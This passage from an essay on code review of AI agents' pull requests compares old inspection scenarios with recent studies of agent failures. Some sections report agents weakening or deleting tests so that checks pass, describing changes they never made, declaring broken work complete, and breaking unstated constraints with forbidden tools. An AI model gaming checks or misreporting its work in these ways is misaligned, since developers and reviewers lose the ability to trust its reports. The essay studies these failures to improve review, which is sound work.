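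Monperrus makes the fullest case for putting effort into review by agents instead of human reading techniques. An agent can take in the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function in a change, whereas a human reviewer typically looks at a diff. It can also write a fix and run the tests. People tend to approve agents' code because it looks right and the tests pass, so Monperrus calls the assurance from their review "illusory". Human review also can't grow as fast as agents' output. Monperrus would have independent agents review most changes and reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

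Others would move human judgement earlier. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain (2026) complains of "rubber-stamp approvals" and reviewers who skim 500-line diffs. In a talk with the same title, Jain proposes checking evidence about a change against its intent instead of reading every line. Jain runs Aviator, a software vendor, whose follow-up, *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, describes a diff as "an artifact of a decision, not the decision itself". On this view, people should review plans, constraints and acceptance criteria (the conditions a change has to meet).

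Following Aviator's advice would take reviewers back to reading requirements, which researchers used in most of the experiments with scenarios. A team that did this might have little use for the Bosch scenarios, but perspective-based reading would become more relevant. For example, before an agent has written any code, someone reading the alarm module's acceptance criteria as a tester might ask what should happen when the same alarm returns after five seconds.

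One can also accept the fourth premise and still want people to review code. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, asks authors to supply tests and other evidence first, and would then use review for "risk, intent, and accountability". If tests and tools catch the routine defects, reviewers have more time for defects that depend on what somebody wanted.

The rejection position has less direct evidence than its confident tone suggests. Monperrus relies on benchmarks in which agents fix reported bugs, and on studies of review systems from 2022 and 2023. In an earlier draft, Monperrus lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as future research, and concedes that without one, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". Models have improved a lot since those systems, and this supports the conclusion better than the cited studies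 do. But the improvement doesn't show how much a person would add to the models' reviews.

The evidence for other alternatives is also thin. In *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, 15 of the 44 documents that take a position offer only arguments. None of the measurements in the collection tests whether a proposed mechanism improves review. Many of the authors have a commercial interest, and CodeRabbit, which makes an automated reviewer, sponsored Beck's newsletter when the post appeared.

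Human review of agents' code may also be more common than the third premise suggests. In a sample of GitHub projects, Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey platform, who may not be typical. Of these, 63% compare agents' output with requirements, 56% inspect diffs, and only 12% rely on another AI tool for review.

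The earlier draft also makes an exception. Monperrus would keep human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". Any change that started from a vague prompt could fall under this exception. If the operators expect no repeated alarms and nobody has written that down, a reviewing agent may have no more information than the agent that wrote the code. A person who has worked with the operators might know, but it is unclear whether a scenario would help that person remember it in time.

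### Only the method of writing scenarios carries over

Supporters of the rewriting position can agree with much of this criticism, because most of it applies to particular scenarios. They argue that a scenario works when its instructions suit the document and its questions suit the likely defects. Basili and colleagues leave both to the scenario's author, who decides what the reader should build and what questions to ask. These decisions may depend on the type of document, the organisation's goals and its past problems. Agents' pull requests are a different type of document with a different history of problems, so supporters conclude that the author should make the choices again, using what people now know about agents. The results will probably look quite unlike the scenarios from Bosch.

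Practitioners have already started on the questions. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents get failing checks to pass by removing tests or weakening the checks. It tells reviewers to look for lower coverage thresholds (the share of the code that tests must run), tests the agent has removed, renamed or skipped, and automated checks that no longer run in every case. It also warns that agents copy patterns from the codebase without enough checking. Real Python's *Review AI-Generated Code* comes with a checklist of mistakes to look for.

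*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* recommends three quick checks, based on measurements of mismatches between agents' descriptions and their code. The reviewer checks whether the diff is empty, whether the description is too short for the amount of code, and whether it contains leftover template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

These lists are only half of a scenario, because the reader doesn't have to build anything. Parnas and Weiss's objection to passive questions also applies to them. A tired reviewer can answer, without really looking, that no tests have disappeared. GitHub partly deals with this by requiring a justification whenever the answer is yes, but a careless no requires none. A scenario could instead require the reader to list the tests that covered the function before the change and find each of them in the new version.

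Developers also seem to adapt their reading to agents without any procedure. When a pull request contains a lot of AI-generated code, 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed pay more attention to whether the change is unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% review it roughly as they do other pull requests. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues claims that a short audit with a suitable checklist finds more problems than weeks of ordinary reviewing. That is an opinion, and the 1990s experiments give little reason to expect so much from a checklist.

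It isn't clear how much of the old material needs replacing. Estes and colleagues started from seven things that reviewers of human code want to know, such as the reason for a change, and added four for agents' pull requests. The four additions are evidence that somebody has verified the change, the change's impact and completeness, whether the description matches the code, and which AI system produced the code. Only the last was new, since studies from before coding agents had already described needs similar to the first three.

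Some of the old questions also still seem apt. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often declare work complete when parts are missing or broken. The Bosch code analyst's question about missing operations addresses this kind of failure. If most of the old questions still apply, the disagreement between transfer and rewriting is mainly about how much editing the scenarios need.

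Scenarios based on agents' past failures need regular updating, because agents change quickly and a failure that was common in 2025 may be rare a year later. Some failures are also too rare to deserve much of a reader's time. Serious mismatches between description and code, for instance, affected only 1.7% of the pull requests in the study of inconsistent descriptions. Three quick checks seem about right for these mismatches, since a reader following a full scenario would usually find nothing.

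The evidence for the scenario-writing procedure is also weaker than the rewriting position requires, because all the favourable experiments on requirements documents involved people who had helped develop the techniques. Nobody seems to have tested whether a team that writes its own scenarios for agents' code would do as well.

### Four questions that divide the positions

The positions disagree on four questions of fact, and someone who holds one of them should expect particular answers.

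| Question | Transfer | Rejection | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reviewers make up for the missing reference document? | Yes. The prompt, the issue and the surrounding code are usually enough. | No. Reviewers will miss unwritten rules or make up wrong ones. | Often, if the scenario has them write reconstructed requirements first. |
| Do scenarios match the defects that agents make? | Mostly. Wrong logic and missing operations occur whoever writes the code. | No, and agents change too fast for any fixed set of scenarios. | The old ones match poorly, but new ones based on agents' failures will match well. |
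| Does guided reading work under the conditions of pull request review? | Yes. Even a single reader benefits from building something. | No. A hurried reader will skip the steps, and the time is better spent on testing. | Yes, if the scenarios are short and suit a diff. |
| Should a person or a model do the reading? | A person, who would otherwise skim. | A model, with people handling the exceptions. | Either, as long as the scenario suits the reader. |

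The answers could differ from team to team. Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that a developer working alone with no users faces different problems from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. *Fagan Inspection*, an entry on a website about coding with language models, recommends formal inspection for safety-critical software, where a missed defect has serious consequences. Two hours of guided reading might be reasonable for a change to a telephone exchange but excessive for a weekend project.

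The first question matters whether a person or a model does the reading. A model can search a repository for unwritten conventions faster than a person can, but like a person, it needs some idea of what the change should do. The answer to the fourth question could make the second and third less important for human reviewers. If models find nearly all the defects that a person using a scenario would find, few teams will train people to use scenarios.

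Scenarios might still be useful in that case as instructions for the models. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) expect reviewers to become supervisors of specialised agents, with people keeping control of the main decisions. Someone would have to decide what each agent looks for, much as the scenario writers at Bosch did for their analysts and testers.

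## Whether a brief prompt can replace a requirements document

The first objection to transfer is that a reviewer of an agent's pull request has no reference document. People sometimes simplify this to say that inspections had requirements documents and pull requests don't, which confuses two uses of a requirements document.

### Two uses of a requirements document

In the NASA experiments, reviewers searched the requirements document for defects and had no earlier specification to compare it with. In the last step of the tester's procedure from Basili and colleagues, readers judged whether a requirement made sense, given what they knew about the application and the general description in the same document. At Bosch Telecom, reviewers read the code and used the specification as the reference document.

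A prompt can be either the document under inspection or the reference for inspecting the diff. In the first role, it is a very short requirements document that someone can check for defects before an agent starts work. Brevity does the most harm in the second role, because a reviewer can't use the prompt to discover that the diff lacks an operation the prompt doesn't mention.

Not every question in the Bosch scenarios depends on the specification to the same degree.

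| Question in the Bosch scenarios | With only the code and a brief prompt |
|---|---|
| Analyst: does each operation agree with its description? | Fails, except for operations that the prompt describes |
| Analyst: does the code lack any specified operations? | Fails, except for operations that the prompt names |
| Analyst: does the code use constants and variables correctly? | Partly survives; the right value may be unwritten |
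| Analyst: are the calculations right? | Survives for slips, fails for a wrong formula |
| Analyst: do functions use one another's interfaces correctly? | Survives; the answer is in the code |
| Tester: is the information for a test case available? | Survives, and a "no" reveals a gap in the prompt |
| Tester: are the branch conditions correct? | Mostly fails |
| Tester: can test cases reach every branch and loop? | Survives |
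| Tester: does the code handle memory correctly? | Survives |

A reviewer who has only the prompt "notify the operator of critical alarms" can't answer the questions that would expose both defects in the alarm module. The analyst can work out that the first function returns true for a severity of 3, but can't tell whether it should. The tester can try a severity of 3, but has no expected result to compare with the output. Neither has any reason to think of repeated alarms. The questions that reviewers can still answer are worth asking, but many of them concern defects that automated tools can also find.

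### How people specify tasks for agents

How bad this is depends on what people tell agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) classified the contents of 718 opening requests from an earlier release of that collection. In 88% of them, the developer gave only a problem statement, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date. Only about 5% mentioned the desired behaviour (for a bug) or the motivation (for a new feature).

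These requests were longer than the word "prompt" suggests. They averaged 1,427 characters, or more than 200 words, although a few long ones may have raised the average. So the main problem is what people leave out. For example, a developer can paste in a page of error messages without describing what the program should have done.

Short prompts may also come with plenty of context. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that over 80% of the 2,801 prompts in one project had 100 words or fewer, and connects this with the project's practice of keeping background knowledge in files that the agents loaded in advance. A reviewer can use such files as a partial reference document if somebody keeps them up to date.

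To measure the effect of sparse requests, Kim and colleagues then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks so that each contained about as much information as a real request. They gave both the original and rewritten versions to seven models. With the rewritten versions, the share of tasks solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, from about 47% to 40%. It fell by 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for new features.

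They also removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models. Leaving out the desired behaviour lowered scores on bug fixes by 8 points. Leaving out reproduction steps or computing environment details made no measurable difference, and neither did casual wording. For new features, leaving out the motivation lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was clear for only one model.

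Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, found a much larger effect. When they removed one to three kinds of information from bug reports and feature requests, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% over 700 trials. Error messages and similar details seemed to matter most, and expected behaviour only moderately. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other result, because Kim and colleagues never removed the description of the failure itself, so they couldn't have found that it matters. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also treat their ranking as tentative, and its confidence intervals overlap.

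Neither experiment used the strongest models available. Better models may infer more from the repository, but they seem unlikely to recover a rule that isn't there.

Longer descriptions are not necessarily better. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (Sayagh, 2025) compared the issues behind merged and rejected pull requests in a set of 3,180 by GitHub Copilot. The issues behind merged ones tended to be shorter, narrower in scope and more self-contained, with hints about the relevant files and how to make the change. Pull requests were merged less often when the issue depended on outside configuration, services or libraries. These are only correlations, and short issues may have done better because easy tasks need less explaining. A merge also doesn't show that the issue covered every requirement, since maintainers can merge a change that lacks something nobody thought of.

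### How agents fill the gaps

Agents can ask about gaps they notice in a prompt, but they seldom do. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns. Many turns need no question, so the figure doesn't prove that agents ask too little. But the developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, which suggests that they would have welcomed a few more questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell underspecified instructions from complete ones, and performed up to 74% better on the underspecified ones when they interacted with the user.

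The type of gap in a prompt makes a large difference. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. The tasks involved tools and files, such as setting directory permissions, rather than pull requests. Five models ran each version in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The experimenters checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the constraints, including any they had not disclosed.

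| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, the agents mostly failed to finish, which a reviewer would probably notice. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as before but violated it nearly every time. The environments contained tempting but forbidden tools, so the agents probably broke rules more often than they would in ordinary work. Still, a reviewer with only a prompt is likely to approve a change that looks complete but breaks an unstated rule, such as the alarm module without its rule about repeats.

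Agents' own questions would do little about this. Huang and colleagues estimated that if agents received full answers whenever they asked for clarification, success would rise by 24 points where the goal was missing but by only about 3 where a constraint was missing. An agent that doesn't know its goal has an obvious reason to ask, but nothing in the task shows it that a constraint is missing.

Real sessions contain both sorts of failure. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which developers corrected or objected to an agent. The agent had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of these, and they traced 44% of the misreadings to underspecified instructions. For instance, one developer asked for pagination and meant numbered pages, but the agent built an infinite scroll.

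The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken a constraint the developer had stated. So even a brief prompt is useful as a reference document, because agents don't reliably follow it. A reviewer should at least compare the diff with each instruction in the prompt. The study's percentages cover only problems the developer noticed, so they are weak evidence of how common silent omissions are. The study also shares some sessions with the collection by Baumann and colleagues, so the two aren't fully independent.

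### Reading the prompt before delegating

Instead of writing a full specification, a team can inspect the prompt before giving it to an agent. The person writing it, or a colleague, reads it as a tester, then as a user, then perhaps as a maintainer of the code. Reviewers at NASA did something similar with perspective-based reading, which has some of its best results there.

The tester's procedure from NASA needs little change to work on a prompt. A reviewer following it asks what information is missing, and would find that the prompt doesn't define "critical" in "notify the operator of critical alarms". The reviewer also asks whether an implementer might interpret the requirement differently. The developer who wanted numbered pages could have caught the misunderstanding by asking this about "pagination".

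Adding a few sentences to a brief prompt might be enough for it to replace a requirements document. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions about an incomplete issue before an agent started work. With an average of three questions per issue, the agent solved 36.8% of the issues, about 88% of its rate with the full text. The conditions were favourable because another model played the user and could answer from the complete issue. The questions it could answer tended to be about visible behaviour rather than the program's internal state. It seems sensible for people reading prompts to ask about visible behaviour too.

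The results will probably be weaker than NASA's. The documents there ran to between 16 and 27 pages, so readers could find contradictions between requirements, which are less likely in a one-sentence prompt. A team also can't have three people inspect every prompt, since much of the appeal of agents is that delegating takes a minute. A single author who plays all the roles may overlook the same thing each time. For most tasks, adding a sentence about the desired behaviour and one about anything that must not happen would probably be enough. Teams could keep a proper reading for changes where a mistake would be serious.

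This substitute also comes too late for many reviewers, who first hear of a task when its pull request arrives.

### Reconstructed requirements and usage-based reading

A reviewer in that position can reconstruct a list of requirements before opening the diff. Laitenberger and colleagues say the first step in writing a scenario is to identify the documents with relevant information about the product. For a pull request, these might be the prompt or issue, existing tests, project guidelines, and similar code. The reviewer then checks the diff for each requirement on the list.

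The order matters because a reviewer who has already read the code may list what it does as the requirements. After seeing a function that sends one message per critical alarm, a reviewer could easily write "sends one message per critical alarm" as a requirement. The worry is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the two orders for agents' pull requests.

The closest evidence comes from usage-based reading, a technique in which reviewers follow use cases through a document. A use case describes how someone does something with the system, such as booking a taxi. Users or their representatives first rank the use cases by importance. Starting with the most important, the reviewer traces each use case through the design or code and notes anything that would go wrong, until the list or the time runs out. One variant sets a time limit for each use case, with more time for the important ones.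 Usage-based readers are given the use cases, whereas perspective-based readers who act as users write use cases or a manual as they read.

*An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, by Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin, tested the technique in spring 2001 on 23 master's students in Sweden. The students inspected the design of a taxi management system with 38 known faults. Eleven followed ranked use cases and twelve used an 18-item checklist. The researchers had sorted the faults beforehand by how much they would matter to a user, based on severity and how often each fault would show.

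The average use-case reader found 75% more of the 13 most critical faults than the average checklist reader, and 28% more of the middling ones. Checklist readers found 62.5% more of the unimportant faults. The difference for the most critical faults was statistically significant, but the overall difference of 21% was not. Use-case readers also found their first fault sooner, after 54 minutes on average versus 74 for checklist readers. The use-case technique seems to direct attention to the more important faults, which should appeal to a team short of time.

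Working from a ranked list suits pull requests well, because a list of five or six use cases takes much less effort than a full specification. But the experiment doesn't show that use cases can replace a specification. Both groups also had a requirements document, and the usage-based readers were instructed to use it as a reference. Without one, a reader might trace the use case "the same alarm returns after five seconds" through the code and see that the operator gets a second message. The use case would raise the question of whether that is wrong, but the reader might not know the answer.

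In a later experiment, *Experimentation with usage-based reading*, Thelin, Erlansson and colleagues (2003) found the technique no better than a checklist for inspecting requirements, so use cases may not help much with reading the prompt itself. In *Evaluation of usage-based reading*, Thelin, Runeson and colleagues (2004) found that it worked better when the use cases were developed in advance than when reviewers developed them while preparing. The only outside evidence here, *A partial replication of Thelin et al.'s Usage Based Reading experiment*, had seven participants and no second technique, so it did not test the advantage over checklists. Its participants did slightly better than the original use-case readers, which suggests that the original group was not unusual.

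The finding about timing weighs against reconstructed requirements, because reviewers would write them during preparation. It doesn't rule them out, since most pull requests would otherwise have no list, and the experiments didn't cover that comparison. It does suggest that a team should keep its lists. Someone who knows the operators could write a short ranked set of use cases for alarm handling, including a repeated alarm and an alarm that clears by itself. Every reviewer of a change to that module could start from it. After a few such changes, the team would have something like a specification for the parts of the system that people change most.

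Reconstructing requirements can also produce false ones. A reviewer who finds a ten-second limit on repeated messages elsewhere in the repository might insist on it here, even though the operators want to see every alarm. Marking each requirement with its source would help the author distinguish guesses from what the issue says, and dispute the guesses more readily.

### A plan written by the agent

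The easiest way to get a longer document is to have an agent write it. Before changing any code, the agent explores the repository and produces a plan or specification, which a person approves and the reviewer later compares with the diff. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a similar process, in which agents would turn what they learn from exploring into a package of knowledge, and the project would review the package before spending time on an implementation. The package would contain more information than a sparse issue and give the project more control than a finished patch from outside.

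The plan may have the same omissions as the diff. An agent that has never come across the rule about repeated alarms will leave it out of both, and a reviewer who sees that they agree may become more confident in the code. Comparing them reveals an omission only if the plan includes something the code leaves out. That does happen, so the comparison is still useful.

If a second model wrote the plan, the two documents would be more independent. This could help if the rule is in the repository and the first agent overlooked it, but probably not if nobody wrote the rule down. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, none of the 20 combinations of model and harness both finished a task and obeyed a constraint that the experimenters had left out.

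An agent's plan is most useful when someone searches it for defects, as reviewers did with the designers' written assumptions in active design reviews. Before any code exists, a person who knows the operators can read the plan as a tester or user would, with far more to react to than a one-line prompt. On reading "Send a message for each critical alarm," they might well ask, "even if it's the same alarm?" Once they have corrected the plan, it is a much better reference for reviewing the eventual diff. An unread plan adds little beyond a record of what the agent intended.

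### Who wrote the prompt

A reviewer's need for these substitutes depends partly on whether they wrote the prompt. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a participatory design study, in which practitioners help design the tools they would use. Seventeen practitioners discussed the difficulties of reviewing agents' multi-file changes in a first workshop, and seven returned to sketch solutions. The researchers then built a prototype and surveyed 43 people about it.

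The researchers start from a model of code review in which the reviewer first works out what changed and why, then analyses the change. They argue that this orientation phase "collapses" if the reviewer also wrote the prompt, because that person already knows the purpose and usually the codebase. Any other reviewer still has to get oriented, and must do so from the change itself because there is no human author to ask. The researchers infer this distinction from their model and did not test it by comparing the two kinds of reviewer.

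The argument is convincing as far as purpose goes. Someone who asked for alarm messages because operators were missing serious faults can tell at once whether the change serves that end. They will also remember the corrections they made during the session, which a later reviewer may never see. But they may not know everything the code has to do. If they didn't think of repeated alarms when writing the prompt, they probably won't think of them during the review either. Such a reviewer needs less help getting oriented but may need as much help as anyone finding omissions, so use cases written by somebody else would be especially valuable.

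A reviewer who didn't write the prompt, by contrast, may think of repeated alarms because they come to the task fresh, but they can't tell whether the author considered the matter and decided against it. The pull request should therefore include the prompt and the developer's later corrections. The tool design that came out of the workshops divides a change into the smallest pieces that can stand alone and links each piece to the corresponding part of the prompt. Following those links from the prompt to the code could also help reviewers find omissions, since it would show which sentences of the prompt have no code attached.

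The survey gives only modest support for the design. Respondents watched an animated demonstration and did not review any code with the tool. On a five-point scale, they gave 3.91 to the view of small pieces and 3.50 to the overview, the part meant to replace a conversation with the author. Heander and colleagues also discarded 54 of the 97 responses because they judged that language models had written them.

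Neither kind of reviewer can recover a requirement that only the operators know. The quickest remedy is to ask an operator, and reconstructed requirements mainly help the reviewer decide what to ask.

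## Whether the scenarios look for the defects agents make

Even with a good reference document, a reviewer may miss a defect if the scenario directs their attention elsewhere. Laitenberger and colleagues designed the Bosch scenarios for human-written C code, and supporters of the rejection position argue that agents make different mistakes. Researchers have published a good deal on what goes wrong in agents' pull requests, but much of it concerns why projects rejected them, and the reason isn't always a defect in the code.

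### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

Many of the studies use AIDev, Li and colleagues' dataset. It ends on 1 August 2025, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so results based on it describe agents that are now several model generations old. Only 33,596 of the pull requests include review comments and detailed diffs. These all come from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, where review is probably stricter than in small personal projects.

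In three studies, researchers sorted rejected pull requests by hand. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) covers Claude Code, while *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) cover several agents. Given their publication dates, the studies mainly describe agents from 2025.

| Study | Published | Rejected pull requests examined | Share rejected for faults in the code or by the agent |
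|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | September 2025 | 92 | 4.4% |
| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | January 2026 | 600 | 24% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | May 2026 | 353 | 35.7% |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest, probably in large part because the researchers used different categories. In all three studies, most rejections had some other cause or no visible one. Reviewers had abandoned 38% of the 600 pull requests in the second study. Other pull requests duplicated an existing one or added a feature that nobody wanted. In the third study, observable failures by the agent explained 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24% for Devin.

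Reviewers who do comment seem to complain mostly about what the code does. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that used a language model to classify why pull requests were rejected. Among rejected pull requests with review comments, functional failures were the most common reason. But in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests, so counts based on comments may partly reflect what reviewing agents tend to flag.

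Some reasons for rejection seem specific to agents, but they are rare. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists seven that occurred only among agents' pull requests, including excessive size (1.5% of agents' rejections) and a lack of confidence in AI-generated code (0.2%).

Rejections also leave out any defects that reviewers missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Rahman and Shihab of what happened to code afterwards. Developers modified agents' code less often than human code. Their changes to agents' code were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs, while the reverse was true of human code. This doesn't establish that agents' code has more defects, because it was modified less often and so could still have had fewer corrections overall.

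### Missing work and misleading descriptions

Few studies count defects of omission separately. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* gives the most direct figures. Reviewers rejected 15 pull requests for incomplete implementations and 19 for incorrect ones, so omissions made up 44% of these 34 rejections. The numbers are small, and there is no matching count for human pull requests. The figures probably understate omissions, since a reviewer can reject a change for missing work only after noticing that something is missing. Another 99 pull requests were apparently rejected for failing tests or builds, and missing code may have caused some of those failures.

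An agent's description of its pull request can affect how easily a reviewer finds an omission. If an agent writes that the alarm module now suppresses repeated alarms but adds no code to do so, a reviewer who trusts the description will miss the defect. A reviewer who looks for the code behind each claim will find it quickly, without needing a specification.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* covers this sort of mismatch in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. The researchers scored how well each description fitted the amount of code changed, the types of file changed and the type of task. They labelled the 406 pull requests below a certain score as seriously inconsistent. They also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand:

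| Type of mismatch | Share of the 432 |
|---|---|
| The description claims changes that are absent | 45.4% |
| The description understates the scope of the change | 22.0% |
| The description is generic or unfinished | 18.8% |
| Other types | 13.8% |

These are shares of the mismatches, so they don't mean that 45% of agents' pull requests contain false claims. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 serious mismatches. They occurred in 8.7% of its pull requests, compared with 0.4% of Devin's. Some of Copilot's may have been unfinished drafts, since the researchers mention leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

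In a test on 600 pull requests, the scoring method missed 45% of those that human annotators had judged inconsistent, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. But the scores do reflect something maintainers care about, since maintainers merged 28% of the seriously inconsistent pull requests and 80% of the rest. They still merged 115 of the inconsistent ones.

People write inaccurate descriptions too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests in AIDev with 5,081 merged human ones. Agents' descriptions resembled their diffs slightly more closely than people's did. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the averages were 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people.

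That is only weak evidence of accuracy. A false claim about repeated alarms might score well because it would use much the same vocabulary as a true description of the alarm module. The comparison also leaves out rejected pull requests, which contain most of the serious mismatches.

### Weak tests, sprawling changes and duplicated code

Some defects don't change what a program does today. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes Devin, that takes these defects into account. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided what a solution would need before they would merge it. Their criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, build and style checks, the agent's own tests, the scope of the change and the quality of the code.

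The benchmark checks an agent's tests by running them on the original code, where they are supposed to fail. Suppose an agent has corrected the alarm module so that a severity of 3 no longer counts as critical. A test that sends an alarm of severity 5 would pass on both the old code and the new, so it provides no evidence of the correction. A test with a severity of 3 would fail on the old code and pass on the new. This check is useful, but tests can meet it and still cover too little. The severity-3 test would meet it even if repeated alarms remained untested.

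Lu and colleagues don't report how often agents' tests fell short. There also seem to be no good figures on how often agents delete or weaken existing tests, although GitHub warns reviewers about it.

The evidence on scope is mixed. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, every pull request rejected for its size came from an agent. But among the merged pull requests that Ogenrwot and Businge compared, agents' changes tended to be smaller than people's and touch fewer files. Both findings could be true if maintainers merge agents' small changes and reject their large ones.

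Agents and people differ more clearly in how much code they duplicate. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports an average score for redundant code of 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, but little difference on more traditional measures of code. Agents added about as many lines as people did (an average of 23.8 against 23.0) but removed fewer (16.6 against 25.5). Duplication is a defect of commission, but it resembles an omission because the diff contains only the new copy. A reviewer has to know or suspect that the project already has a function for the job.

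### What maintainers object to when the tests pass

The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses real issues from open-source projects and grades solutions by running tests. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests by AI models, most of which had passed the tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in the second half of 2025.

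The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, without knowing which pull requests came from models. They would have merged only 68% of the human changes, so they were either strict or inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the models' passing solutions. The models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so this isn't a fair comparison between models and people.

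The maintainers recorded whether the main problem was a functional fault, damage to other code, or poor quality, such as ignoring the project's standards. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing solutions. With Claude 4 Opus, many solutions that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker.

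The maintainers had instructions to ignore missing tests, so the results don't cover weak tests. The researchers also didn't separate functional faults into omissions and commissions.

One FrontierCode task shows how a solution can behave correctly and still be unacceptable. The agent must write a function that prints warnings to the error output and use it everywhere the program issues a warning. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a tester comparing outputs would find nothing wrong. But if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go to the file.

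When Lu and colleagues published the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, with larger tasks and stricter criteria that place more emphasis on thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%.

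The reference solutions also changed 67% more files on average, so the drop cannot all be attributed to a lack of thoroughness. A solution that fails an essential requirement scores zero, but one that meets them all can still lose points for lesser faults. A score of 45.5% therefore does not mean that maintainers would refuse the other 54.5% of solutions.

Cognition writes that models still struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes. The first two weaknesses could easily lead to omissions like the missing rule about repeated alarms. But the scores combine every kind of failure, so they don't show how common omissions are in code written by the 2026 models.

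### Which of these defects the old scenarios target

The Bosch experiment used a narrower range of defects. Laitenberger and colleagues wanted inspections to catch the defects that the company was finding late, during integration testing, when each cost roughly 5,000 German marks to find and fix. About half of these originated in the code. The experiment therefore used the kinds of defects that testing reveals, which leaves out duplicated code, needless changes and weak tests.

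| Defect in an agent's pull request | Omission or commission | Targeted by a Bosch scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | Commission | Yes, by both |
| Missing operation | Omission | Yes, by the analyst's, if the reference document mentions it |
| Change claimed but absent | Omission | Yes, if the analyst treats the description as a specification |
| Change made but not described | Commission | Partly; the analyst's comparison could reveal it, but no question asks about it |
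| Damage to other code | Either | Partly; the analyst checks interfaces, but only within the module |
| Weak, altered or deleted tests | Either | No |
| Unnecessary changes | Commission | No |
| Duplicated code | Commission | No |
| Departure from the project's conventions | Commission | No |

The scenarios match agents' functional defects fairly well, which supports the transfer position. METR's maintainers still found some functional defects, even though agents usually run tests before they open a pull request. The scenarios for requirements are harder to compare with agents' code. The missing-functionality scenario from Maryland, for example, has the right aim, but its instructions are for a formal requirements notation. At least one of the Bosch questions will often be useless because languages such as Python manage memory automatically, which leaves the tester little to check.

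The scenarios' gaps are mostly in maintainability and tests. The maintainability gaps aren't specific to agents. A Bosch team reading human code for everything that might bother a maintainer would have had much the same problem. Laitenberger and colleagues knew of Votta's report that most issues raised in code inspections concern maintenance, and they suggested a maintainer as the first candidate for a third perspective if two left too many defects undetected.

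### What a mismatch would cost

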